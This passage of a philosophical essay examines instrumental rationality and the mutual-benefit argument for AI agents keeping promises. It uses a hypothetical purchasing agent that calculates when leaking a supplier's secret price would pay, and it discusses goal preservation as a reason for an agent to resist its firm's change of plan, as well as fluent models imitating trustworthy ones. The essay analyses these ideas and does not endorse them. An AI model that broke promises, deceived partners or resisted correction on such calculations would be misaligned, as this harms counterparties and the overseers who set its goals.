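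Both versions of the principle also apply to fewer cases than they seem to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), an agent is incoherent in the relevant way only if it intends an end, believes it will achieve the end only if it now intends the means, and doesn't intend the means. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth and knows that pulling it will hurt isn't incoherent if she doesn't intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends it. A student who intends to earn a doctorate needn't already intend to file the final paperwork.

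Moral norms rarely pass this test. Even if a leak has an 80% chance of being discovered, the purchasing agent doesn't believe that it must keep its promise to get cheap pumps, since the supplier might never find out. Leaking would be a bad gamble, but it wouldn't be incoherent in the way the instrumental principle forbids.

### How reasons pass from ends to means

Raz's alternative begins with whether the end is worth pursuing. He argues that when we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have a reason to carry out any one of the available plans that would make it possible. He calls this the *facilitative principle*. If I have good reason to be in Oxford, I have reason to take the train or to fill the car with petrol, though not to do both. The farmer has no reason to poison the well, and therefore no instrumental reason to get the arsenic. Niko Kolodny argues that there is no reason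 to be coherent for its own sake, but he also accepts that some reasons are instrumental.

The facilitative principle applies whether or not the agent has the end. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and feeds her two-year-old merely to stop the crying or avoid prosecution. She plainly has a reason to feed the child, and it would be strange to grant this but deny that she has a reason to buy food. Her not caring about the child affects neither reason.

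Cheap pumps are presumably worth having, so the purchasing agent has an instrumental reason to protect the discount. But as on value-based accounts generally, that reason does not come from the agent's goal.

How much of the reason for an end reaches the means is a further matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book but probably won't write the review even if he accepts the commission. He seems to have less reason to accept than a colleague who would finish the job. The purchasing agent is in a similar position if another copy of it, working from the same memory, is likely to leak the price on Friday. Keeping quiet on Tuesday then does little for the discount. (Benjamin Kiesewetter resists this verdict about Procrastinate. If he ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, he can't do everything he ought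 to do.)

Sometimes having an end gives an agent no reason to take a particular means to it. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a patient's first drug is sure to relieve the pain, and a second would interfere with it and then combine with it to bring about the same relief. Even the slightest drawback would be enough reason not to give the second drug, which suggests that there was no reason to give it in the first place. Likewise, if the firm's mail filter is certain to delete the secret price from the agent's email, the agent has no instrumental reason to spend even a second rewriting the email to remove it.

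### An agent with a worthless end

An artificial agent's only end could be worthless. For example, an eccentric might leave money to run a program that adds one to a number every second, though nobody will ever read the number. The program rents a server and pays for the usage it reports. The server company checks every report and will cut the program off at the first lie, so honesty is a necessary means to the program's end. The program knows this, so it believes that it can keep counting only if it intends to report truthfully.

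If the program keeps its end and this belief but doesn't intend to tell the truth, it is instrumentally irrational. Yet on Raz's view, its end gives it no reason to tell the truth, because there is no reason to keep the number going up. The program can therefore be irrational for breaking the norm even though its end gave it no instrumental reason to keep it.

That sounds paradoxical, but Raz explains that irrationality can be a malfunction rather than a failure to do what one has reason to do. People who don't take the means to their ends are defective in their ability to carry things through, even when it is lucky that they failed. The farmer who forgets to buy arsenic is a worse agent than one who remembers, even though his forgetting is better for his neighbours. In the same way, the program's lie would reveal a fault in how it gets from goals to actions, and an engineer would be right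 to look for a bug.

If the server company knows that the program works properly and can't lie undetected, it can expect accurate reports. But it doesn't yet know whether the program has a reason to report accurately.

The program may have other reasons to be honest. On a value-based account, the harm a lie would do to the company could count against lying, whatever the program's end is. Under the facilitative principle, if accurate reports help the company pay its engineers, and paying them is worthwhile, there is also an instrumental reason to report accurately, even though paying them is not one of the program's ends. Annabel's reason to buy food was of the same kind. So an agent with a worthless end can still have instrumental reasons to keep norms, provided that it is the sort of thing that can have reasons. However, nothing in its end leads it to act on them.

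Most ends that companies give artificial agents are neither worthless nor obligatory. Way describes someone choosing between the beach and the mountains, both worth visiting. Once this person has chosen the beach, it would be irrational for them not to take the means to getting there, even though it was never true that they ought to go. A principle that only transmits *oughts* from ends to means can't explain this. Raz's principle does better because it starts from undefeated reasons. He also allows that adopting a worthwhile goal can activate reasons that were conditional on having it. A stamp collector, for example, has a reason to buy a rare stamp that other people lack. The purchasing agent may have acquired reasons of this kind when the firm set it to work on pumps instead of valves.

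### The desire theorist's answer

Desire-based accounts can easily accept that reasons pass from ends to means. As Way points out, their defenders can say that wanting something for its own sake is a reason to pursue it, and that this reason passes to the means. But they can't easily deny that the counting program has a reason to be honest, or that the farmer has a reason to buy arsenic.

One response is to accept that the farmer has a reason and explain why it sounds wrong to say so. The encyclopedia gives the example of a college that can improve its policies only by killing an old don who vetoes every change. It sounds monstrous to say that there is any reason to kill him, but perhaps only because nobody would bother to mention a reason that others so vastly outweigh. Mark Schroeder has defended this type of explanation, and Raz has also used it.

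The claim that other reasons outweigh a poisoner's reason to buy arsenic is less convincing for an artificial agent with only one desire. A human poisoner usually also wants to stay out of prison, keep some friends and think well of himself, so even a theory that weighs reasons by desires can recognize reasons against buying arsenic. If a machine wanted nothing except a poisoned well, the theory would give it no reason against buying arsenic. The desire theorist would then have to base the weight of reasons on something other than the agent's desires, or accept that the machine ought to buy it.

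Another response distinguishes senses of "ought". Schroeder has argued that the narrow principle is true of what one *subjectively* ought to do, in the sense that Williams's gin drinker ought to take a sip if he reasonably mistakes the petrol for gin. Stephen Finlay suggests an instrumental sense, in which "you ought to buy arsenic" means roughly that you won't poison the well unless you buy it. That may well be true, and a detective could use it to predict the farmer's movements. In the same sense, the counting program ought to tell the truth. But in this sense, saying that someone ought to do something no longer recommends doing it, so the principle loses most of its interest on Finlay's answer.

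Schroeder's broader case for a desire-based account of reasons rests on naturalism, the view that nature is all that fundamentally exists. Sylvan and Chang describe this as perhaps the central argument on his side. If facts about reasons are just facts about what agents want and what would bring it about, we don't have to posit a separate, mysterious realm for them. Critics think the problems with such accounts outweigh this advantage, since they have trouble explaining the reasons that morality, and even self-interest, gives people.

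The two camps have also argued about what Raz was claiming. Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, took him to mean that no reasons are instrumental in any way that has to do with ends. Raz replied in *Instrumental Rationality* that he had never denied that there are instrumental reasons, only that having a goal is, or provides, a reason. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. When an agent's end is a good one, the two sides will often recommend the same action, but they disagree about the farmer and the counting program.

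Desire theorists also can't simply adopt the wide version. If everyone ought to avoid incoherence whatever they want, at least one requirement doesn't depend on desires. Way mentions the possible reply that every rational agent might share some desire that supports the requirement. Showing this would take considerable argument even for people, and it would be harder for artificial agents because a designer chooses what they want.

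### Doing without instrumental rationality

Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, thinks both versions of the principle rest on a mistaken picture of how actions are related. When someone builds a toy house for fun, laying each block is part of building the house, not a *means* to building it. Sylvan argues that buying the blocks is a precondition that puts the builder in a position to start, and so isn't a means either. Once we sort a project's steps into parts and preconditions, few or none remain for the instrumental principle to explain.

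Sylvan also argues that treating one's own actions as means, as one treats a fork or a paintbrush, is a kind of alienation. Someone who regarded their own hand movements that way would be like a puppeteer working their own body. The nearest everyday cases are jobs that people do only for the pay. Sylvan thinks rationality should not require anyone to treat their actions this way.

A further argument starts from Sylvan's assumption that being rational always makes an attitude better in some respect. If taking the means to an end were valuable only for what it produced, it could not add this value, just as a cup of coffee, good or bad, is no better for having come from a reliable machine.

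Sylvan proposes that people act *for the sake of* values, rather than taking means to ends, and that they may respect values as well as promote them. For example, a person who respects a housemate's privacy knocks before entering. In the circumstances, knocking is what respecting the housemate's privacy consists in, rather than a means to some further state of respected privacy.

In the pump case, this distinction gives us two different agents. One wants the discount and keeps the price secret to protect it. The other values dealing honestly with suppliers and sees that keeping the price secret is part of doing so here. A lower chance of discovery weakens only the first agent's reason to keep quiet. But someone would have to give the second agent honest dealing as a value. Sylvan's account describes well what it is to reason from such a value, but it doesn't show how wanting cheap pumps could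 lead an agent to hold it.

Redescribing the discount-seeker's silence as a precondition for cheap pumps doesn't help the supplier either, since an agent can abandon a precondition as readily as a means once it is no longer needed. The argument from alienation assumes that the agent can find its work meaningful or meaningless, and nobody has shown that a purchasing agent can. Sylvan also limits the paper's explicit target to rationality and doesn't directly oppose desire-based theories of reasons, so a desire theorist could accept much of the paper and still hold that the agent has a reason to protect the discount.

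### Ends that an agent can drop

On the wide version, an agent can become coherent by giving up its end. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) defend a related claim about advanced AI in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They dispute part of the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping their current goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. It might fail in *ends-rationality*, choosing ends for good reasons, but the thesis concerns only *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to whatever ends one has.

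An online discussion of the paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* includes the case of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she drops the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. There was no cake to eat on Monday before she dropped the goal, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal. Southan grants that keeping a goal is usually rational, because it usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The claim is only that dropping a goal isn't instrumentally irrational.

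One critic replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall and is passing up a necessary means to it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that means-rationality normally forbids agents to deprive themselves of a means they will need, but not when that means is having the goal, since by the time the wall stays unpainted, Marian no longer has the goal of painting it. The critic responds that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, rather than in failing to reach the goal.

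The critic seems right about Marian on this point. While she is deciding about the button, she intends to paint the wall, believes that she will do so only if she presses it, and doesn't intend to press it. The wide version forbids this combination. If she had given up the goal then, she would have avoided the charge of irrationality, as Ronya perhaps does. So the argument is more plausible for an agent that drops its goal outright than for one that keeps it for now and lets it lapse later. But even Ronya may be irrational if Sergio Tenenbaum is right that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it, an idea that Andreou (2023) discusses.

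Other replies come from decision theory. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t and V_t the agent's way of scoring states at that time. One kind of agent maximises the expected value of ΣV_0(s_t), scoring the whole future by the goal it has now. Another maximises the expected value of ΣV_t(s_t), scoring each period by the goal it will have then. The first has a reason to protect its present goal. The second doesn't, but one participant in the discussion notes that it would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. Southan replies that the argument is about what rationality requires and doesn't depend on either formula. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also uses decision theory and finds a bias towards preserving desires even when an agent's intrinsic desires are chosen at random.

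The difference can determine whether an agent keeps a promise. Suppose the first supplier is certain to discover the leak after six months, and the firm has announced that its purchasing agent will then pursue fast delivery instead of low cost. Over two years, leaking saves $100,000 at the second supplier but costs $150,000 at the first, which charges its list price for the eighteen months after it discovers the leak. An agent that judges the full two years by its present goal therefore keeps its promise. An agent that counts money only while saving money is its goal considers just the $25,000 it gains in the first six months, so it leaks.

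Goal preservation would make the agent a more reliable partner here, but it would also give the agent a reason to resist the firm's change of plan. If Southan and colleagues are right, an agent that drops its goal makes no instrumental mistake, and it loses any reasons for keeping its promises that depended on that goal. A supplier relying on those reasons would want to know who can change the agent's goal and how quickly.

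### Too thin an idea of rationality

AI researchers usually treat rationality as maximising expected utility. An agent ranks actions by Σp(s)u(s), where p(s) is the probability that the action will lead to outcome s and u(s) is how much the agent values that outcome. This covers the risky cases that the instrumental principle leaves out, including the leak, and gives the same verdicts we reached earlier at 30% and 80%. But the formula takes both u and p as given, and critics have objected to both.

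Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, object to taking the ends as given. They discuss the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who criticises what he calls the standard model, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. Russell warns that people rarely specify an objective precisely enough to rule out disaster, and compares the danger to King Midas's wish. He proposes that machines pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what these are, so that they have an incentive to ask for guidance and let people switch them off.

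Wright and Sparks welcome this but think it doesn't go far enough, because people can want bad things. If the farmer made it perfectly clear that he wanted the well poisoned, a machine that was uncertain only about his wishes would have nothing left to ask him. They want machines to respond to normative reasons for adopting ends, and this responsiveness would also explain why uncertainty about ends is part of intelligence. They don't claim that machines need autonomy in Kant's sense.

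They also say that a machine that pursues pointless ends efficiently isn't really intelligent. This looks partly like a dispute about the word "intelligent". Defenders of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, can call the machine competent instead and still worry about it. The more important point, which fits Raz's account, is that a machine with only the capacity to find means can be coherent but can't tell whether there is any reason to do what it is doing.

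In *Explaining Why Instrumental Rationality is Insufficient for Ethical Behavior*, Tardif, Beaudoin and Peterson (2026) criticise proposals to build artificial moral agents (machines with explicit moral programming) at least partly as expected-utility maximisers. They argue that maximising expected utility is not enough for ethical behaviour and that such machines also need *epistemic* rationality, which concerns how well an agent forms its beliefs.

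Suppose the purchasing agent puts the chance of discovery at 30% because it never checked whether the two suppliers talk to each other, when evidence it could easily have found points to 80%. Leaking maximises expected utility given the agent's estimate, so it leaks. Better inquiry would have led it to keep the promise. But if the evidence had pointed to 5%, better inquiry would have made the agent more confident about leaking. Epistemic rationality corrects an agent's mistakes about what its end gives it reason to do, so an agent with a bad end may become more dangerous to deal with as its mistakes are corrected.

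## The argument from mutual benefit

So far the purchasing agent has weighed one leak against one discount. A more ambitious argument concerns what kind of agent others will deal with. The first supplier offered its discount because it expected the agent to keep the price secret, and an agent that nobody trusts gets no such offers. If trustworthy agents get deals that others can't, even an agent that only wants cheap pumps may have a reason to be trustworthy.

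Thomas Hobbes published an early version of this argument in *Leviathan* in 1651, and David Gauthier gave it its best-known modern form in 1986. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent can achieve more of its ends if others cooperate with it.
2. Others will cooperate only if they expect it to keep its side of the agreement.
3. They can tell, better than by guessing, what kind of agent they are dealing with.
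4. So an agent does better if it is disposed to keep agreements with others who are so disposed, even when breaking one would pay.
5. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
6. The agreements that rational agents would make and keep on these terms contain much of morality.

None of these steps requires the agent to care about anyone else, so the argument suits an agent with no moral ends.

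### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* reproduced by Standard Ebooks, Hobbes has a character called the Foole argue against keeping agreements. The Foole accepts that people make covenants (binding agreements) and that breaking one may be called injustice. But he asks why injustice should be against reason when it benefits the person who commits it, especially if the benefit is great enough to put that person beyond other people's power. His example is seizing a kingdom.

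Hobbes thinks promises don't bind when neither side has any security that the other will perform. The Foole's challenge therefore arises only where some power can enforce the covenant or the other party has already performed. The purchasing agent is in the second situation, because the first supplier has already cut its price.

Hobbes replies that we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee, so a reckless act that turns out well by luck was still unreasonable. He also argues that where there is no government, nobody can survive without allies. Someone who breaks a covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Others would accept him as an ally only by mistake, and he can't reasonably rely on their mistakes for his survival.

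The reply depends heavily on the penalty. For Hobbes, exclusion means death, so even a small risk of it outweighs most gains. The purchasing agent risks only a $100,000 discount. But suppose the firm's private discounts are worth $1 million a year, and every supplier would stop offering them if the leak came out. A 5% chance of discovery would then cancel the $50,000 gain. The reply also depends on others finding out, since they learn nothing from a covenant broken in secret. Scholars disagree about how to reconstruct the reply. *Hobbes' Reply to the fool* criticises the versions by Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton but defends Hobbes's conclusion that keeping covenants is rational.

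Hobbes's better-known remedy is a sovereign who punishes people for breaking covenants. Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, tried this on artificial agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Standard learners often fail to cooperate when cheating brings more reward in the short run. Long let the agents take account of how their opponents were learning and vote by majority to set up a sovereign, which altered their rewards. These agents learned to cooperate. But a sovereign that alters the rewards removes the incentive to cheat, so the experiment is evidence for enforcement and provides little evidence about agents that could still gain by cheating.

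### The prisoner's dilemma

In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) restates the problem in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another. He defines an egoist as anyone who maximises some value of their own, whatever it is, so the purchasing agent counts as an egoist even if it doesn't care what happens to itself.

Egoism works well for what Gauthier calls parametric choice, where the agent can treat its surroundings as fixed. For example, a buyer in a perfectly competitive market takes prices as given and picks the best bundle of goods. Egoism runs into problems in strategic choice, where the agent and others adjust to each other. Gauthier considers two complaints about egoism in these cases.

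One complaint against egoism is that it can be inconsistent. Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, and Brian wants to go only if Jane is there, so whatever they do, one of them will have chosen wrongly. Gauthier finds this complaint unproven, because each of them can leave the decision to chance. Given the preferences he assigns them, if Jane goes with probability 2/7 and Brian with probability 3/5, neither can expect to do better by choosing differently.

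The other complaint is that egoism is self-defeating, and he thinks this one succeeds. His example is the *prisoner's dilemma*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners deciding whether to confess.

Suppose two firms' purchasing agents agree to swap reports on how reliable their suppliers are. An honest report takes work, and a useless one takes none. The table shows each agent's points, with the first agent's points first.

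| | Second agent is honest | Second agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent is honest** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent is honest, the first gets 5 points by cheating and only 3 by being honest. If the second cheats, the first gets 1 by cheating and 0 by being honest. Cheating is better in both cases, and the second agent can reason the same way. Both therefore cheat and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had been honest.

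The pump promise has a similar structure, except that the supplier moves first. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this version the farmer's dilemma, after David Hume's story of two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. They could help each other with the harvest, but neither expects the other to return the favour, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Likewise, a supplier that expects the purchasing agent to leak whenever leaking pays won't offer the discount. The agent's readiness to take an extra $50,000 would then cost its firm $100,000.

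Some problems of cooperation are easier. Long cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who prefers to model the social contract as a *stag hunt*. It takes two hunters to catch a deer, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by hunting the deer if the other does too, so they need confidence in each other, but neither is tempted to cheat. Gauthier's argument has to work in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by cheating even if the other is certain to be honest.

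### Repeated dealings

The usual solution is to repeat the interaction. Suppose the two agents swap reports every month indefinitely, and each follows the rule "be honest until the other cheats, then cheat forever". Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to the next month compared with this one.

- Staying honest is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which equals 3/(1 − w).
- Cheating now is worth 5 this month and 1 in every later month, which equals 5 + w/(1 − w).

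Honesty is at least as good when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The weight w can represent patience or the chance of another month. A post in Discover uses the same payoffs and finds that permanent retaliation withstands constant cheating if the partners meet more than (5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 2 times. The two results agree because a game with a 50% chance of continuing after each round lasts two rounds on average.

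We can do the same calculation for the pumps. Suppose the first supplier always learns of a leak after exactly a year. A leak saves the firm $50,000 in the first year. In each later year, the firm still saves $50,000 at the second supplier but loses the $100,000 discount, so it is $50,000 worse off. The agent serves its end better by keeping the secret if w is more than 0.5. But if the firm has told the agent to consider only this year's costs, w is 0 and the agent leaks.

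An agent must be more patient to benefit from honesty when retaliation is milder. The strategy *tit for tat* begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, an agent can cheat once, accept one month of retaliation and return to honest dealing. It gets 5 and 0 in those two months instead of 3 and 3, so honesty is at least as good for the agent only if 3 + 3w ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3.

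Tit for tat won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. But in a later tournament that closely copied Axelrod's, it finished fourteenth out of fifty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how well a strategy does depends on which other strategies it meets.

Repetition also leaves two gaps in the argument. If both agents know which month is the last, each has reason to cheat then, so neither has anything to lose by cheating the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. In practice, people rarely cheat for this reason until near the end. Even with no last month, constant cheating by both sides is stable, because neither gains by being the only honest one. Repetition therefore makes honesty reasonable between partners who already expect it of each other, but it doesn't show that rational agents must come to be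 honest.

Gauthier wants to show that an agent can have reason to keep an agreement even when it will never meet the other party again. An agent that is honest this month for the sake of next month's report is still a straightforward maximiser, which chooses on each occasion whatever serves its ends best.

### Gauthier's argument for a single meeting

*Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) compares the straightforward maximiser with a constrained maximiser, which keeps fair agreements with others it expects to keep them. The constrained maximiser cheats when it expects to be cheated, so it is hard to exploit.

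Gauthier thinks people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not perfectly. If everyone's disposition were fully visible, constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and straightforward maximisers would have nobody to exploit. Constrained maximisers would have no way to tell whom to trust if dispositions were completely hidden.

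Let exploiting someone be worth 1, mutual cooperation *c*, no cooperation *n*, and being the victim 0, with *c* greater than *n*. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, it misjudges its partner and becomes a victim with probability *q*. In all other cases, neither agent cooperates.

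A constrained maximiser starts from n. It gains c − n when it meets another of its kind and they recognise each other, which has probability rp. It loses n when a straightforward maximiser takes advantage of it, which has probability (1 − r)q. Its expected payoff is

n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn.

A straightforward maximiser also starts from n. It gains 1 − n when it meets a constrained maximiser and exploits it, which has probability rq. Its expected payoff is

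n + rq(1 − n).

Setting the first expression greater than the second and dividing by rq(c − n) gives Gauthier's condition. Constraint pays when

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/[r(c − n)].

The ratio p/q compares how likely constrained maximisers are to recognise each other with how likely they are to mistake straightforward maximisers for constrained ones. The first term on the right compares the gain from exploitation with the gain from cooperation. The second term represents the loss from meeting straightforward maximisers, which grows as they become more common.

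Suppose n is 1/3, c is 2/3, and half the population is constrained. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so the threshold is 3. In both rows of this table, constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time.

| Chance of being exploited (q) | p/q | Constrained maximiser | Straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.400 | 0.467 |

So doubling impostors' success rate is enough to reverse the result. This also gives straightforward maximisers a motive to get better at seeming trustworthy.

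The share of the population that is constrained, r, matters just as much. With these payoffs, constraint is the better strategy when p/q exceeds 1 + 1/r, so if a tenth of the population is constrained, p/q has to exceed 11. With p/q at 4, more than a third of the population has to be constrained. If agents switch to whichever strategy does better, a population that starts at 40% constrained will become more cooperative, and one that starts at 30% will become less so. Gauthier argues that a population of constrained maximisers would be rationally stable, but the formula doesn't explain how a population of straightforward maximisers would become constrained.

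*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) repairs one part of the model and criticises another. The formula assumes that two constrained maximisers either both recognise each other or both fail to. But if each has an independent 90% chance of recognising the other, then in 18% of their meetings only one recognises its partner and cooperates, and the partner cheats. Franssen allows for this accidental exploitation and works out limits on the probabilities.

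His main criticism is that the argument may work only for a single rational actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. Such a newcomer can treat r as fixed, but when everybody chooses a disposition at once, r depends on what they all choose, and the choice becomes strategic again. Treating r as fixed is a fair approximation for a company that releases one purchasing agent into a large market, but a poor one if three companies supply nearly all the agents, because each company's choice then changes r for the others.

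### From the disposition to the act

Suppose the purchasing agent is better off being a constrained maximiser, and gets the discount because it is one. A week later, it could leak at a 30% risk of discovery and expect to gain $20,000. Does it have most reason to keep quiet?

Derek Parfit's discussion of *rational irrationality* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests that an act may be irrational even if it results from a disposition that was rational to acquire. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. While drugged, he begs the robber to kill the children he loves. Taking the drug was rational, but the begging is not. Similarly, a disposition to keep promises might be worth having even if some of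 the acts it leads to are mistakes.

Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle* (1983) raises a doubt about whether an agent can acquire the disposition. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will have the money by morning, and you may then change your mind. You know now that by the afternoon you will have nothing to gain from drinking the toxin, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it. A straightforward maximiser that tries to promise secrecy has the same difficulty, because it knows that once it has the discount, it will have no reason to keep quiet if leaking would benefit it.

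Gauthier replies that Parfit judges each act by the theory in dispute. Calling it irrational to keep the promise because leaking would have benefited the agent more assumes that rational agents maximise on each occasion. Gauthier holds that if constrained maximisation is a rational disposition, the choices it produces are rational too. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, by MacIntosh, describes Gauthier's position as the view that the correct theory of rationality is whichever one would best advance the aim of rationality if we obeyed it. Straightforward maximisers lose deals that constrained maximisers get, so by this test the straightforward theory is wrong.

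Defenders of Parfit can answer that a theory may be useful to accept and still be false. If a bank lent only to people who believed in astrology, everyone would have a reason to believe in it, but astrology would be no truer. Gauthier needs rationality to be different. He can say that facts about the planets don't depend on what we gain by believing them, whereas a theory of instrumental rationality can be judged only by how well it helps us achieve our ends. The disagreement probably depends mainly on whether rationality is a standard for single choices or for ways of choosing.

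Threats are a harder case for Gauthier. Suppose the purchasing agent is disposed to carry out its threats, and this usually wins it lower prices. It tells a supplier that it will cancel every order unless the price falls to $850, although cancelling would shut its own firm's factory. The supplier refuses. If acting on a rational disposition is rational, it seems rational to shut the factory. Gauthier defended a conclusion of this kind about nuclear deterrence in 1984, but changed his view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). There he argues that it is rational to carry out a plan only if the agent does better by carrying it out than if it had never adopted the plan.

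The revision gives sensible results. The agent's promise gets the firm a $100,000 discount it would not otherwise have had, so the agent should keep quiet even when leaking would pay more. The person in Kavka's puzzle should drink the toxin, since getting a million dollars and a day of illness is better than getting neither. But the agent whose threat has failed should not shut the factory, because that would leave its firm worse off than if the agent had never made the threat.

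Even so, the critic can ask why the agent should care how it would have done without the promise. The agent has already promised, and its only options now are to keep quiet or leak. Someone who thinks reasons depend only on what an agent can still bring about will find the revised theory as unpersuasive as the first.

### Why artificial agents are a better case

These difficulties look different for an agent that somebody builds. A person can't acquire an intention just because having it would be profitable, but a developer can train or program a disposition into an agent before it meets any supplier, so it doesn't matter whether the agent could have adopted it on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that agents whose intentions are visible may do better if they can adopt irrevocable rules of action instead of following whatever they intend when the time comes.

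An artificial agent's disposition might also be easier to detect than a person's. If suppliers could inspect it reliably, q would fall to 0 and a constrained maximiser would never be exploited. By Gauthier's formulas, constraint would then be advantageous as long as there were other constrained maximisers and they sometimes recognised each other. Engineers would have to make the agent's disposition detectable, but the argument would no longer rest on the uncertain premise that others can tell what kind of agent they are facing.

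Current language models don't meet that requirement, since neither inspection nor testing is reliable enough yet. Fluent models may even be harder to judge than people, since a straightforward maximiser can write the same messages as a constrained one. If so, q goes up, which can make constraint a losing policy, as the table shows.

Agents might also cooperate because they are copies of each other. Suppose both firms that swap reports use the same model with the same instructions, so that the two agents choose alike with probability *x*. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's will expect 3*x* from honesty and 5(1 − *x*) + *x* from cheating. Honesty has the higher expected payoff when *x* is greater than 5/7 (about 71%). Causal decision theorists object that one agent's choice doesn't affect the other's, so cheating still gains more whatever the other does. As the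 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this dispute closely resembles the one over Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor fills a box according to what it expects the chooser to do, and both views still have defenders. The argument also doesn't apply to the first supplier, which isn't a copy of the purchasing agent.

The man who took the drug chose to become irrational and then acted irrationally. When a firm builds the disposition into its purchasing agent, the firm makes the choice and the agent acts. Even Parfit could agree that the firm has an excellent instrumental reason to build an agent that keeps its promises. Whether the agent itself has an instrumental reason to keep a promise when a leak would serve its ends better still depends on whether a reason to have a disposition is also a reason to act on it. If the agent's only end is cheap pumps, and its reasons for each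 act depend only on how well that act serves this end, then the firm has built an agent that sometimes does what it has less reason to do.

### Danielson's players

The philosopher Peter Danielson agrees with Gauthier that rational choice can include moral constraint, but wants to test the idea by building agents. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) writes computer programs that he calls moral robots and enters them in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They do better than their amoral competitors.

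In Danielson's setting, players are programs that can read and run one another, so a player can make its move depend on how the other would respond. This can also cause endless loops. If one program must match its opponent's move and the opponent must do the opposite of the first program's, no pair of moves satisfies both. Even a program that waits to see whether its opponent cooperates may never move when it meets a copy of itself. Danielson therefore had to approximate the strategies he wanted with programs that could reach a decision against themselves and a range of familiar opponents.

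Two of his programs did well. The constrained maximiser cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return. The *reciprocal cooperator* cooperates only if the other player would both cooperate in return and cheat if it were cheated. The two programs act differently when they meet an unconditional cooperator, which cooperates no matter what. The table applies the earlier payoffs to the results that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Each row gives that player's points.

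| Player | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional cheat | Against constrained maximiser | Against reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Unconditional cheat | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained maximiser | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If each player meets one of every kind, including its own, the reciprocal cooperator gets 12 points, the constrained maximiser 10, the unconditional cheat 8 and the unconditional cooperator 6. The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the constrained maximiser, and it does better whenever it meets a player who won't retaliate.

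This is awkward for anyone who hopes to derive morality from mutual benefit. The reasoning that favoured the constrained maximiser over the cheat now favours a player that exploits the trusting and the defenceless. Danielson's book follows its chapter "Reciprocal co-operation" with one titled ["A moral monster?"]. In its defence, the reciprocal cooperator discourages players from cooperating with cheats, which helps to keep cheats from prospering. But exploiting an unconditional cooperator teaches it nothing if it can't learn to retaliate. A customer-service agent trained to give every caller the benefit of the doubt might be in this position.

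### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz later gave a more exact account of cooperation between readable programs in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's text before it moves. Suppose both submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise cheat." They cooperate and get 3 points each. A player who submits anything else will be cheated and get at most 1 point, so neither can gain by switching, even though they meet only once.

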